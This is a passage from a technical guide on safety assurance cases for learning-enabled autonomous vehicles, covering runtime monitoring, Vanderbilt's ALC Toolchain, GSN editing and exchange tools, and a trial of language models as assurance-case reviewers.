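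Hawkins and Ryan Conmy point out that an assumption can be correct at deployment and become incorrect later. For example, the cart may stop within 4 metres, as assumed, until the manager has the floor repainted with something slippery. The earlier tests were still good evidence about the old floor.

This answer is incomplete because a safety case usually covers the whole operating life, and tests on the old floor can't support claims about the next ten years. From the start, the case should include a plan for how the operator will notice that an assumption no longer holds and what the cart will do in the meantime. For example, staff could test the brakes every Monday and take the cart out of service if it needs more than 4 metres to stop. They would then be responding to the new paint with a procedure the assessor had already approved.

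### Who may authorise an update

A vehicle's software can make some changes on its own. It can recalculate figures, mark a claim as doubtful, and apply a rule the assessor has already approved, such as slowing the vehicle as its estimated risk rises. It shouldn't be allowed to clear such a doubt or relax a limit without human approval, because the same bad data could both prompt the change and justify it.

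Abeywickrama and colleagues similarly assign low-impact claims to automation and high-stakes claims to people. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to collect the monitoring data, but which one depends on the system and its regulator. For cars, collecting the data may involve the manufacturer, fleet owners and service centres. A sensible rule would be that the developer's safety engineers must approve every changed claim, and the regulator must also agree if the change affects the conditions of its approval.

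An assurance case is harder to keep valid when the software reconfigures itself in service. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and Gerasimou, 2018) proposes a method for such systems that combines verification before release with verification during operation. Nobody will review the new configurations one by one, so the assessor has to approve the method that checks them.

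### When the monitor is wrong

If low sun dazzles the cart's camera and the monitor doesn't detect it, the estimate in the earlier example stays at 0.0004 collisions an hour while the true rate is 0.022. If the manager has raised the speed limit because the estimate was so low, having it is worse than having no estimate.

A monitor that has stopped working is fairly easy to detect. In an example from Denney and colleagues, evidence counts only if the monitored signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. A monitor that keeps sending wrong results is harder to detect. Copilot, one of the tools used on the NASA rover, can prove that a monitor's code matches its specification, but the specification may contain the wrong threshold.

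The cart then depends on protections that work without the monitor, such as its speed limit, the laser brake and workers who report near misses. The safety case should show that these protections are enough for as long as a faulty monitor could go unnoticed. The operator can shorten that time by testing the monitor, for example by shining a bright lamp into the camera once a week and checking that the monitor reports it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect regular reviews of all the monitoring criteria, even when nothing has triggered one.

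## An open toolchain from system model to assurance argument

When the depot cart's developer retrains the network, somebody has to find every test result that came from the old version and every claim that cites one of those results. If the only record is a folder of files with names like "model_final_2", the search is slow and will probably miss something. A toolchain links the tools so that each step stores its output with a record of its inputs. Vanderbilt University's ALC (Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems) Toolchain supports the work from the first design diagram to the assurance argument. A cyber-physical system is a machine that software controls, such as a car or an underwater robot.

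### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the toolchain through DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA launched the programme in 2017 with a meeting for prospective bidders, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017). DARPA complained that existing safety standards were mostly written for systems that have a human operator and stop learning once they enter service.

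The programme's aim was "continual assurance". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as assurance of safety and correct function that developers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate as the system and its surroundings change. DARPA also promised publicly available tools for commercial and military use. "Publicly available" is a weaker promise than "open source", because a tool can be free to use on a website without outsiders having the right to copy or change its code.

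Research teams had to try their methods on "challenge problems" with military vehicles in the air, on land and under water. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results after 18 months. Boeing worked on taxiing aircraft with the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies, in the collaboration that also produced the TaxiNet tests. Their software detected an obstacle and steered a small test aircraft round it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera feed. HRL Laboratories put a laser-based ground detector with machine-checked proofs on an off-road military vehicle, which had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map.

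DARPA gives no failure rates or numbers of runs for any of these. Its account shows that the methods worked on real vehicles at least once, but this would not support a claim in a safety case. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said the technology still needed important work before it could be deployed, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

### One job through the toolchain

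Gabor Karsai has led the Vanderbilt project since 2018. In *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, he gives it three aims: to verify learned components where possible, to monitor them in operation, and to formalise the safety argument so that software can re-evaluate it. The toolchain is where these meet. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, demonstrate it on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed. An engineer's job goes through six steps:

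1. **Architecture.** The engineer draws the vehicle as a block diagram, with blocks for the camera, the path planner, the low-level controller, the fins and the thruster. The blocks come from a shared library, and each connection between software blocks carries a defined type of message.
2. **Implementation.** A block can have several alternative implementations. The path planner has two, a conventional algorithm and a neural network, and the engineer selects one for each experiment.
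3. **Simulation campaign.** The engineer sets the surroundings, the mission and the simulator's options. A campaign then repeats the experiment while changing chosen values, such as the layout of the pipe.
4. **Training.** The engineer selects data from earlier campaigns, a network design, the training code and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The toolchain sends the job to a server with suitable hardware.
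5. **Evaluation.** The engineer puts the trained network into the planner block, runs a new campaign and analyses the results in a notebook, which is a web page that combines code with its output.
6. **Argument.** In a GSN diagram in the same tool, the engineer links a solution node to the stored results and to the component they concern.

The toolchain can also turn the block diagram into skeleton code for ROS, the Robot Operating System, free software that passes messages between a robot's programs. When an engineer changes the diagram and regenerates the skeleton, the toolchain preserves hand-written code, according to Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

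Both planners in step 2 fit the same block and exchange the same messages, so the engineer can run identical missions with each and attribute most of any difference in results to the planner. The conventional planner can also produce training data for the network.

The link in step 6 improves on ordinary practice, in which a solution node often contains only the title of a report. A reviewer can follow the link to the data, and from there to the network that produced them. The reviewer still has to judge whether the data support the claim, because an engineer can link excellent results to an unrelated claim.

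### How the toolchain lets someone repeat a run

The design diagrams are stored in WebGME, a modelling environment where several people can edit the same diagrams at once in their browsers. WebGME saves every change as a new version and gives it an SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code calculated from the content, so even renaming a block produces a different hash. WebGME stores only the differences between versions, but an engineer who has the hash can still retrieve the exact design that was tested two years ago.

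Simulation data and trained networks are too big for this database, so the toolchain keeps them on separate file servers. According to Vanderbilt University, each run produces a small metadata file to link the two, with the parameters and configuration needed to repeat the run and the addresses of its input files. For a training run, the metadata file lists the address of every data file and, if training started from an existing network, includes a copy of that network's metadata. The metadata go into the versioned database, and the configuration files stay with the results on the file server.

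Suppose a reviewer of the pipeline follower doubts a test result. The result's metadata identify the network tested, the network's metadata identify its training data, and the training data's metadata identify the simulations that produced them. If the developers discover that the planner in those simulations had a bug on sharp bends, they can search the records for every other network trained on data from the same runs. Without the records, they might have to retrain everything to be safe.

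Vanderbilt describes hashes for versions of the design, but not for data files or network weights, which the metadata identify by address. If someone replaces a data file and keeps its name, the record does not change. Storing a hash of each file in the metadata would expose the replacement and add almost no overhead.

Repeating a run doesn't guarantee the same numbers, because training normally starts from random weights and a simulator that runs in real time may deliver messages in a slightly different order each time. An exact repeat would require the random seeds and the version of every program involved. The toolchain helps with the versions by running its services in Docker containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, but this works only as long as somebody keeps the containers. For a safety case, it is usually enough to repeat the campaign several times and check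 that the original result falls within the spread of the new results.

### The pipeline follower

The simulated vehicle has a forward-looking camera, four fins, one thruster, and sensors for speed and position. The path planner chooses a heading, and a conventional controller converts the heading into commands for the fins and thruster.

The conventional planner uses ground truth, in this case the pipe's exact position, which is available in the simulator but not on a real vehicle. It therefore can't be used at sea, but it can generate training data. As it steers the simulated vehicle along the pipe, the simulator records the camera images and labels each one with the planner's heading. This avoids careless mistakes in labelling by hand. But the planner has the pipe's position even when the camera image doesn't show the pipe. An image of bare sand may then be labelled with a precise heading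 that no network could work out from the image, and developers should remove such examples.

Hartsell and colleagues ran each simulation twice, first undisturbed and then with random noise that pushed the vehicle off its path. A network trained only on undisturbed runs has no examples of how the pipe looks from off the path, where its own small errors will soon take the vehicle. At 1 metre per second, a steady heading error of 5 degrees moves a vehicle almost 0.9 metres sideways in 10 seconds. The disturbed runs provide pictures from such positions, along with the headings that lead back to the pipe.

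The team tried several image networks before choosing a modified version of DAVE-2, which NVIDIA had designed to steer a car from camera images. They compared each network's heading with the ideal one and measured how well the vehicle kept its distance from the pipe and whether the pipe stayed in view.

They also built a safety case of about 100 blocks and published a simplified version. Its top goal is that the vehicle never collides with the pipeline. One supporting subgoal is that the network outputs a safe heading. The other is that the developers have identified and dealt with possible dangerous behaviours. One solution node cites a statistical analysis of test data and links to both the network and the simulation results.

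### What the simulations covered

All the simulations used for the training data had a flat seabed and clear water. The pipe's layout varied, but its size and colour did not. A network could do well in these simulations by following anything of that colour, just as the cart's network might learn to report orange vests. Such a network might fail to follow a pipe covered in weed or half buried in sand.

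The collision goal has a less obvious problem. The network's heading included an upward or downward component, but the controller discarded it and held the vehicle at a fixed depth. If that depth is above the top of the pipe and the seabed is flat, no heading the network chooses can steer the vehicle into the pipe. The simulations are a reasonable test of whether the network keeps the pipe in view, but avoiding a collision depends much more on the depth controller. The simplified argument nevertheless supports the collision goal with a claim about the heading. The full safety case may treat depth separately.

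On a real seabed, the fixed depth would itself be dangerous. Even with a good heading, a vehicle that starts 3 metres above the bottom will hit it after 60 metres if the seabed rises 1 metre in every 20.

Hartsell and colleagues plot the vehicle's depth error and its distance from the pipe over time, but they don't report how many test runs they made or how many failed. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 100 missions with 95% confidence would take about 300 missions without a failure. They also used the evaluations to choose between networks, and report no separate hidden test of the kind AMLAS requires. At the time, the toolchain's only formal method for networks was to estimate their possible outputs, which the paper says is typically not enough to assure a complete system.

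These gaps reflect the paper's purpose of showing how the tools fit together. The campaign feature could have filled some of them with little extra work. Ten pipe layouts, three seabed slopes and three levels of visibility make 90 combinations, or 180 runs if each is run with and without disturbance. A solution node can link to a campaign of any size, so the link alone doesn't mean the evidence is strong.

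The same paper describes DeepNNCar, a tenth-scale model car with a camera and a neural network that steers it round a track. The car uses a version of the Simplex architecture, with a lane-detecting controller as the backup. A later paper, summarised by Vanderbilt University, reports that blending the two controllers' commands led to 60% fewer departures from the track than using the network alone. The car learned how to blend the commands through reinforcement learning, so a safety case for this design also needs evidence about the blending.

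### Automating the sequence

In the first version, engineers had to start each step manually, copy results into the next one and keep checking whether a job had finished. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2020) adds a way to draw the whole sequence as a diagram and run it automatically. If a job fails, the engineer fixes the fault and resumes from that point, without repeating the jobs that succeeded.

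Their example is a more ambitious underwater vehicle with two learned components. One labels every pixel of a sonar image as pipeline, seabed or obstacle. The other uses these labels to steer, and was trained by reinforcement learning in randomly generated simulations. After training, the workflow runs the second component in the simulator with learning switched off and measures how well the complete vehicle does its job. This is a better test than the training reward, because a component can earn a high reward while the vehicle behaves badly.

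Workflows can also contain loops, in which a short program examines the results, decides whether to continue, and changes the settings for the next round. Loops are convenient for improving a network but risky for producing evidence. If a loop retrains until a network passes the test, some networks will pass by luck, and an automatic loop can try dozens in a weekend. The test inside the loop should therefore guide development only. After the loop has stopped, somebody should run a fresh test for the safety case and use it once. The toolchain's records include failed attempts, so it is possible to check whether this was done.

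### The public release of March 2023

Vanderbilt University (2023) publicly released the toolchain on 16 March 2023. Its example is the BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater robot, whose software does much more than the 2019 pipeline follower. Besides following a pipe, the simulated robot can visit waypoints, avoid obstacles, and return home when its battery runs low. According to Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, the same software has been prepared to run on the real robot.

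A user can run the example in scripted ("headless") or interactive mode. In scripted mode, she sets options such as the mission file and the fault-detection method in a form, and the toolchain runs the simulation and stores the results. This mode is for running campaigns and producing evidence. In interactive mode, she opens a code editor in the browser, types commands and watches the robot move, which is better for finding out why a run failed. A video tutorial, *Working with the IDE in ALC Toolchain* (2021), demonstrates the interactive mode with low-battery and return-home scenarios.

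In one demonstration, one of an underwater robot's thrusters loses much of its power 45 seconds into a mission. A learned component identifies the fault, a monitor assesses whether that diagnosis is reliable, and the software redistributes the work among the remaining thrusters. Another program continually calculates where the current heading could take the robot. If the robot might hit something, it makes an emergency stop, then rises straight to the surface. Surfacing is a sensible fallback in open water but not under ice, a ship or an offshore platform, so a safety case would need to exclude those places.

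The two walkthroughs on the release page cover running the simulation and viewing or plotting the results, but not building the safety argument. A newcomer has to go to the documentation and papers to learn how to connect evidence from the simulation to a claim.

### Old software underneath

The release page doesn't list a licence, and publishing code doesn't by itself give others permission to modify or redistribute it. A team should check for a licence in each repository it plans to use, and ask Vanderbilt if there isn't one. The underwater simulator beneath the example does have a licence, which ROS Index's *uuv_simulator* page lists as Apache 2.0. That licence allows modification and commercial use.

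The age of the software is a bigger obstacle:

| Software | Version named for the toolchain or example | State of support |
|---|---|---|
| ROS | Kinetic | Support ended in April 2021; support for the last version of the original ROS ended in May 2025 |
| Gazebo, the general robot simulator | None | Support for the original Gazebo line ended in January 2025 |
| UUV Simulator, the underwater extension | None | Last update on 15 June 2020; installation packages for ROS Kinetic, Lunar and Melodic only |
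| TensorFlow, the machine-learning library | None | Current versions have support; version 1 does not |

ROS Kinetic had been out of support for almost two years when Vanderbilt made the release. The original training code was presumably written for TensorFlow 1, since the first paper on the toolchain appeared in April 2019, several months before TensorFlow 2. Much TensorFlow 1 code needs changes to run on version 2. The release page shows no date later than March 2023.

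Old software can still run in containers, which may be good enough for a student or researcher who wants to repeat the example. But such software is a poor basis for a new product because nobody fixes its security holes. UUV Simulator's developers describe it as a research prototype that is not ready for production use.

Moving the example to current software would be a substantial project. ROS Index lists no version of UUV Simulator for recent releases of ROS, so a team would have to adapt the simulator or replace it. The simulated water resistance, sonar and camera images might then differ a little, so the team would have to run the campaigns again before citing them in a safety case.

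### The tools portal

DARPA directs people who want the programme's tools to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The portal offers "design studios", which are toolchains that run on its servers, and open interfaces that let other researchers add tools. It lists about 25 tools from the programme, and far more of them generate evidence than build arguments from it. Eight are listed under formal verification and only one under assurance arguments, although the ALC Toolchain can build arguments too.

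The portal's *ALC Toolchain* entry describes a larger system than the 2019 paper does. The larger system adds models of requirements, hazards and, through ReSonAte, changing risk. Engineers can link all of these models to the system diagram. Anyone can create an account and launch the toolchain from a browser.

This saves newcomers from installing old versions of ROS, but it makes them dependent on whoever pays for the servers. An earlier hosted version, CPS-VO's *ALC Design Studio*, was on a community website for research on cyber-physical systems, and its page is now in that site's archive. A vehicle may stay in service for 20 years, so a developer who used a hosted tool for a real safety case would need to export the argument, data and metadata, and check that they can be read without the tool.

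### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

The 2019 toolchain lets a reviewer follow a link from a claim to its evidence, but Hartsell and colleagues describe no warning when the evidence goes out of date. After someone retrains the network, the solution node still links to the old results. A reviewer who checked the metadata would see that they are out of date.

Vanderbilt's later tools address this problem. Karsai and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Assurance Provenance*, call it the next challenge in software documentation, and by 2024 the group had working tools. Karsai, in *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, presents them as a response to current software development, with its frequent small releases and open-source parts that change independently of the project. These changes make a safety case out of date if engineers write it only once,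 at the end of a project.

The first change is that the argument is now stored in text files. Engineers can edit it as a GSN diagram or as text in the Visual Studio Code editor, and each view updates the other. They can also keep the files in the version-control system Git, next to the code the files describe. If somebody changes a claim from "in 99% of missions" to "in 95% of missions", a reviewer can see the old and new lines side by side, along with who made the change and when. The same change is easy to overlook in a large diagram.

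The second is depi, a database of dependencies. Engineers record links from a requirement to the function that meets it, and then to the software model, the code, the test, the test result and the claim. Other programs monitor the code, the models and the argument for changes. When something changes, depi can follow the links forward to find the claims that may be affected. It can also follow them backward from a claim to everything the claim relies on.

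Karsai's example is an underwater vehicle that must always be able to return home. The argument has four parts: the software correctly estimates the remaining battery charge, it plans a safe route back, the controller reacts properly when the charge becomes critical, and these parts work together. If an engineer rewrites the battery estimate, links lead from the changed file to its tests, to the claim about the charge and to the claim about the whole, so the engineer can repeat only the relevant tests. Karsai shows the dependencies after a change and again once they are "cleaned". Cleaning a link should mean that somebody has checked the claim, but a hurried engineer could presumably clean it without checking.

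The database also can't follow a link that nobody recorded. In Karsai's scenario, the team adds a side-scan sonar so that the vehicle can inspect pipelines. The team will naturally link the sonar to the inspection requirement and the new software. But the sonar also uses power, which shortens the distance from which the vehicle can get home. Unless someone has linked the sonar to the battery estimate, the database won't show that the sonar affects the claim about the remaining charge.

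Linking everything to everything would not solve this, because every change would flag every claim and people would stop reading the warnings. Karsai lists the complexity of these relationships and simultaneous edits by several people among the remaining challenges. For the sonar, the team could keep a power budget that lists every device on the vehicle and link the battery claim to that one file. Adding the sonar would mean editing the budget, which would flag the claim.

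## Tools for writing, exchanging and reviewing assurance cases

Any drawing program can produce the depot cart's seven-node diagram, but real cases are much larger. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control case that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. At that size, people lose track of which claims still lack support and which report belongs to which claim. Specialised editors therefore store the argument as data, so software can check its structure, fill in patterns and compare the evidence with the project's records.

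### What software can check

gsn2x is a small program that draws GSN diagrams from text files. The bottom of the cart's argument would look like this:

```
G2:
  text: The network reports anyone visible ahead at 6 metres
  supportedBy: [Sn1]

Sn1:
  text: Report on 400 trial crossings
```

The program's manual, gsn2x's *Basic usage*, lists 28 checks. Among other things, gsn2x checks that:

- every goal and strategy has support or carries the mark "undeveloped"
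- no two elements share a name
- every link leads to an existing element of a suitable kind
- no goal ends up supporting itself

The cart's full argument passes all 28 checks, although the cart can still hit a worker who steps out from behind a rack. The checks do not test what the text means, so gsn2x would also accept the argument if G2 read "The network is blue". They are still worth running, because gsn2x would have rejected a published safety case for an infusion pump, studied by Yu and colleagues, in which two different goals are named G3.

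Filling in patterns saves more work. Suppose a pattern repeats the goal "{hazard} is acceptably controlled" for each hazard. If the cart's hazard log has 12 rows, a tool can write 12 goals from it. When somebody adds a row, the tool adds an unsupported goal, which the checks report. The tool can't identify hazards missing from the log.

AdvoCATE, NASA's editor, can partly automate this. It keeps hazard analyses, requirements, bow-tie diagrams and arguments in one linked model (NASA, *AdvoCATE*). Denney and Pai (2018) explain in *Tool support for assurance case development* that they built it because other tools offered little or no automation for filling in patterns or dividing an argument into modules.

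York's AMLAS tool is narrower in scope. It guides a team through the AMLAS activities, builds the component's safety case as the team adds documents, and shows how much is left to do. Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP launches AMLAS tool to support use of leading methodology* (2022) announced it on 30 May 2022. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy still offers a prototype for Microsoft Visio, a commercial drawing program, which appears to be the same tool because it has the same functions and is dated May 2022. This kind of progress display counts documents, so it can show the work as complete even if the documents are poor.

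Outdated evidence is harder to catch. The gsn2x manual includes a command that lists every solution in the argument whose title is missing from a separate list of the project's documents. If the developer retrains the network and the new report keeps the old title, the command does not detect the change. Putting the network's version in the title fixes this, because the old title is then missing from the current list and the command reports it.

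ACME, the tool that accompanies an engineering method called ACCESS, links claims to design models and safety analyses outside the case, and can re-evaluate the case automatically during development and in operation. Its developers demonstrated it on an autonomous underwater vehicle. Like Vanderbilt's dependency database, it can follow only the links that somebody has recorded.

### SACM, and what a case can lose in transit

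A supplier might write the argument for the cart's detector in one tool while the cart's manufacturer uses another. One solution is to build translators between each pair of tools. Denney, Pai and Pohl's *AdvoCATE* describes translation to and from the formats of other widely used editors. But the number of translators grows quickly as tools are added. Safety Critical Systems Club's *Tools*, a list last updated in May 2025, has eight entries, and connecting every pair in both directions would take 56 translators. With a shared format, each tool would need only two translators, one in each direction, for a total of 16.

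The Object Management Group, an industry body for software standards, publishes a format for exchanging assurance cases called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). A metamodel defines what kinds of items a model may contain and how they may connect. SACM has separate packages for the argument, the artefacts that serve as evidence, and the terms that appear in claims.

ETN-SAS's *Assurance Case Notations*, an introduction from a European research network, maps GSN to SACM 2.0. Goals G1 and G2 become claims. Strategy S1 becomes an inference from G2 to G1, and solution Sn1 becomes a citation of an item in the artefact package. Assumption A1 becomes a claim labelled "assumed".

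Context C1 ("Indoors, lights on, dry floor...") can be translated in two ways. If it only points to a description of the depot, it becomes a citation. If it asserts that the depot is like this, it becomes an assumed claim, like A1. The diagram doesn't record which one the author meant, so whoever writes the translator has to decide. This ambiguity could leave nobody checking whether children visit the depot. According to ETN-SAS, software can fully translate GSN diagrams into SACM. But even when a translation includes every node, whoever wrote the translator may have decided a question that the diagram's author left open.

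Tools also support different parts of GSN. AdvoCATE supports patterns and modules, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club. gsn2x doesn't support patterns, but it can record counter-goals, which are GSN's way of writing defeaters. If a case moves from gsn2x to a tool without counter-goals, its objections may be lost, making the case look stronger. When a case moves from GSN to CAE, the reasons that a CAE case should include may be missing because the GSN author never wrote them.

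Links to evidence can also break if they point to a supplier's file server that the manufacturer can't access. A sensible test is to export the case, import it into the other tool, export it again from there and compare the result with the original. Counting the elements of each kind would reveal missing counter-goals, but somebody still has to read the context nodes to check them.

SACM can help only if tools and companies use it. ETN-SAS found no published industrial application after the beta version of SACM 2.1 appeared in 2020. gsn2x has no option to write SACM files.

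### Free to download, open source, free to adapt

A tool that is free to download may not come with the right to modify or redistribute it. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that allows both. Argument patterns are documents, so anyone publishing a changed pattern needs a licence that allows adaptations, whatever tool they use to draw it.

The table shows what public descriptions of six tools stated, as of October 2026.

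| Tool | Main function | Licence | Source code | Release named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvoCATE (NASA) | Edits arguments and links them to hazards, requirements and bow-ties | Not stated | No public download; contact the developer | 2.0 |
| AMLAS Tool (York), for Visio | Guides a team through AMLAS and builds the component's safety case | Free to use; no licence stated | Not stated | Version 1, May 2022 |
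| ACCESS, with its tool ACME | Links a case to engineering models and re-evaluates it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Eclipse OpenCert | Manages safety and security assurance, and reuse between projects | Open source; licence not named | Open source | 1.0.0, undated |
| TEA Platform (Alan Turing Institute) | Builds cases collaboratively, mainly about ethical principles | MIT | Public | 0.1.0 |
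| gsn2x | Checks and draws GSN from text files | MIT | Public | 4.0 |

The MIT licence lets people use, change and sell gsn2x as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Its author first released it under a Creative Commons licence, then switched to MIT as more suitable for software. gsn2x comes as a ready-made program for Windows, Linux and macOS.

The TEA (Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance) Platform has the same licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. A British government case study, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, describes its purpose as showing how data-driven technologies follow ethical principles and best practice. The platform is still at an early stage, and in January 2026 its *Changelog* gave no release date for version 0.2.0. Its developers recommend versions before 1.0 for research, testing and evaluation, and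 its *Versioning strategy* makes a thorough security review one condition for releasing 1.0. A vehicle manufacturer should probably wait for that review before storing a confidential safety case on the platform.

OpenCert covers a wider range of work. EclipseCon's *Eclipse OpenCert* lists support for outside assessors and suppliers as well as the developer. But Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse OpenCert 1.0.0 (Neon 3)* requires Java 8 and a 2017 version of the Eclipse programming environment, so a team should check whether a newer release exists before committing to OpenCert.

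An open licence doesn't guarantee maintenance. NASA's *CertWare Safety Case Workbench Software* is open source, but NASA describes it as older code and offers no technical support. AdvoCATE has no public download, but it has named developers whom a team can contact. The D-Case Editor, which is on the Safety Critical Systems Club's list, appears not to have been updated since 2011. Because a vehicle may outlast its assurance tool, it is a good idea to keep the argument in a format that people can read without the tool, such as the plain text files that gsn2x uses.

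### Publishing a modified AMLAS pattern

Hawkins and colleagues published the 2021 AMLAS guidance under a Creative Commons Attribution-NoDerivatives licence. Anyone may copy and share it with credit, but no one may publish an altered version. York clearly intends teams to fill in the pattern for their own systems, and the SMIRK team did so publicly. The restriction matters when someone wants to publish a modified pattern.

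Paterson and colleagues released the accepted version of their 2025 article under the Attribution licence, which lets people adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the original. Anyone publishing a modified pattern should therefore start from the article, name its authors, link to the licence and state what has changed.

This isn't quite enough for someone who wants to restore the Stage 6 goal about the model's own mistakes, because that goal is only in the 2021 guidance. Copying it into a published pattern could count as adapting the older document. That person can ask York for permission, as the guidance invites people to do, or write a new goal in different words, because copyright covers York's text and diagrams but not the idea that a safety case should deal with a detector's errors.

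### Language models as authors

A language model can write something plausible in every blank, including those a conventional tool would leave empty for lack of data. This makes it useful for drafting but also risky.

Yu and colleagues describe several earlier experiments. Odu and colleagues (2025) rewrote argument patterns as logical rules and had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o generate complete cases from them. They later built an online tool, SmartGSN, around the method. Shahandashti and colleagues (2024) used similar rules to describe the parts of an argument and how they connect, then asked GPT-4 Turbo for defeaters. Viger and colleagues (2024) also generated defeaters with a GPT model, sorted them by topic and proposed ratings for their quality. Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed work of this kind and concluded that it doesn't yet show whether language models can do assurance tasks.

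Yu and colleagues give no scores for these experiments, and generated arguments are hard to score fairly. Comparing one with an engineer's version rewards similar wording, but "the cart stops within 4 metres" and "the cart stops within 7 metres" differ by only one character. The cart detects people at 6 metres, so only the first stopping distance is short enough.

### A trial of language models as reviewers

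Yu and colleagues tested language models on a different task, reviewing cases that people had written. They took four criteria from the GSN standard:

- **Comprehension:** a reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence.
- **Well-formedness:** the structure has no errors, such as circular support.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** the text is complete and unambiguous.
- **Criticism and defeat:** the premises are enough to support the conclusion.

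The team gave each model the text of a case, one criterion and an explanation of GSN. The simplest prompt asked for a rating and suggestions. A second version added steps for finding an issue, describing it and proposing a correction, and a third also included an example of a human review. Four models reviewed four cases against four criteria with three prompts, and the team ran each combination five times, for 960 reviews. The cases included the infusion pump, a messaging server and the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts how other road users will move. All four cases were small, with at most 76 elements each.

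No agreed list of the faults in these cases exists, so the team couldn't calculate what share of them the models found. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) after agreeing guidelines with a colleague. These are the results with the third prompt, averaged over the four criteria:

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
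| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Informativeness measures how concretely a review explains itself, and coherence measures how free it is of invented or nonsensical content. All four models did very well on informativeness but only moderately on usefulness. Yu and colleagues also average the three ratings, and DeepSeek-R1 has the best average, 1.95. This average makes the reviews look better than they would to an engineer who has to act on them.

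The models also rated the cases themselves, and their average ratings fell between 2.5 and 3.75 out of 5. But on individual reviews they agreed about as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings are similar, so these values may exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, a rating of 3 from one of these models gives an assessor almost no information about a case.

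The models' comments were better than their ratings. In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the goal about preventing overinfusion had no support, and suggested test results that could provide it. Gemini reported the same fault but wrongly claimed that the other goal named G3 also had no support. All four models sometimes missed duplicate names and unsupported goals. gsn2x always finds duplicate names and any goal that has neither support nor an "undeveloped" mark. Developers should run checks like these first and use a language model only for questions about meaning.

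The models performed worst on expressive sufficiency, partly because they had no access to the documents that the cases cited. They often criticised evidence because they hadn't been given it. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether a language model would detect a bad test report.

DeepSeek-R1's defeaters can also be too vague to be much use. One for the Baidu case was that the same operational test logs supported a claim about design and a claim about operation, and might not cover both. An engineer would still have to check the logs for gaps, and could raise the same doubt about almost any evidence. A specific objection, such as that the logs contain no night driving, would be much more useful. Yu and colleagues call this a rebutting defeater, but it is an undercutting one because it only casts doubt on the evidence.

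The four models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. Even a better model would need to see the evidence to judge whether the claims are supported. The results may overstate the models' ability, since the cases were public and could have been in their training data.

### Saved effort and arguments nobody has thought through

The main argument for using language models is that writing a large assurance case by hand may take months. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can help human reviewers but can't replace them. They didn't measure how much time an engineer would save. If a model makes 40 comments on a case and an engineer needs six minutes to check each one, checking takes four hours, no matter how many of the comments are useful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering the models' reviews could increase the cost of a case.

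Saving time on drafting can be a disadvantage, because much of the benefit of an assurance case comes from the work of writing it, as when an engineer tries to connect G2 to G1 and thinks of the racks. A language model could produce a tidy argument for the cart in seconds, including a context node about a dry floor and adult workers, because most depots have both. Nobody would need to visit this depot and notice the loading door. The text would also read well, so a reviewer would have less reason to suspect that no engineer had thought about it.

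Language models are probably better used to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, while engineers write the claims themselves, because a poor defeater wastes a few minutes, whereas a false claim that sounds right can hide a hazard. Reviewers may stop looking for problems when the software finds none, which is known as automation bias, so they should write down their own objections before reading the model's. It is also unwise to have the same model draft and review a case, because it may miss the same things both times.

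Developers can get around the lack of an agreed list of faults by planting their own. They could change the cart's stopping distance from 4 metres to 7, remove a hazard or attach the test report for an older network, then count how many of these faults the model reports. Giving the altered case to some engineers with the model's comments and to others without them would show whether the comments help engineers or make them less careful.

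## What outside teams have reproduced and extended

Outside engineers can reproduce a published assurance case by rerunning the code to see whether it works, repeating the tests and comparing their results with the published ones, or studying the argument and deciding whether the evidence is good enough. They can extend it by changing something, such as the detector or the operational design domain, and building a new case from the old one.

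Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Code may run perfectly and produce exactly the published numbers, even though those numbers never supported the claim. A careful reader may also find a serious gap without running anything. Each activity needs different material:

| Activity | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Rerun the code | The source code, a file listing the exact versions of its libraries, and the simulator if the tests use one |
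| Obtain the same evidence | All of that, plus the data, trained weights, settings and original results |
| Judge the argument | The full argument, the requirements, and results detailed enough to check |
| Build a changed case | Everything above, permission to adapt it, and the reasons why the first team rejected other choices |

The reasons for rejecting an option are easy to leave out because the finished system contains no trace of them. Without those reasons, a new team may spend weeks rediscovering what doesn't work.

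### SMIRK and its empty country road

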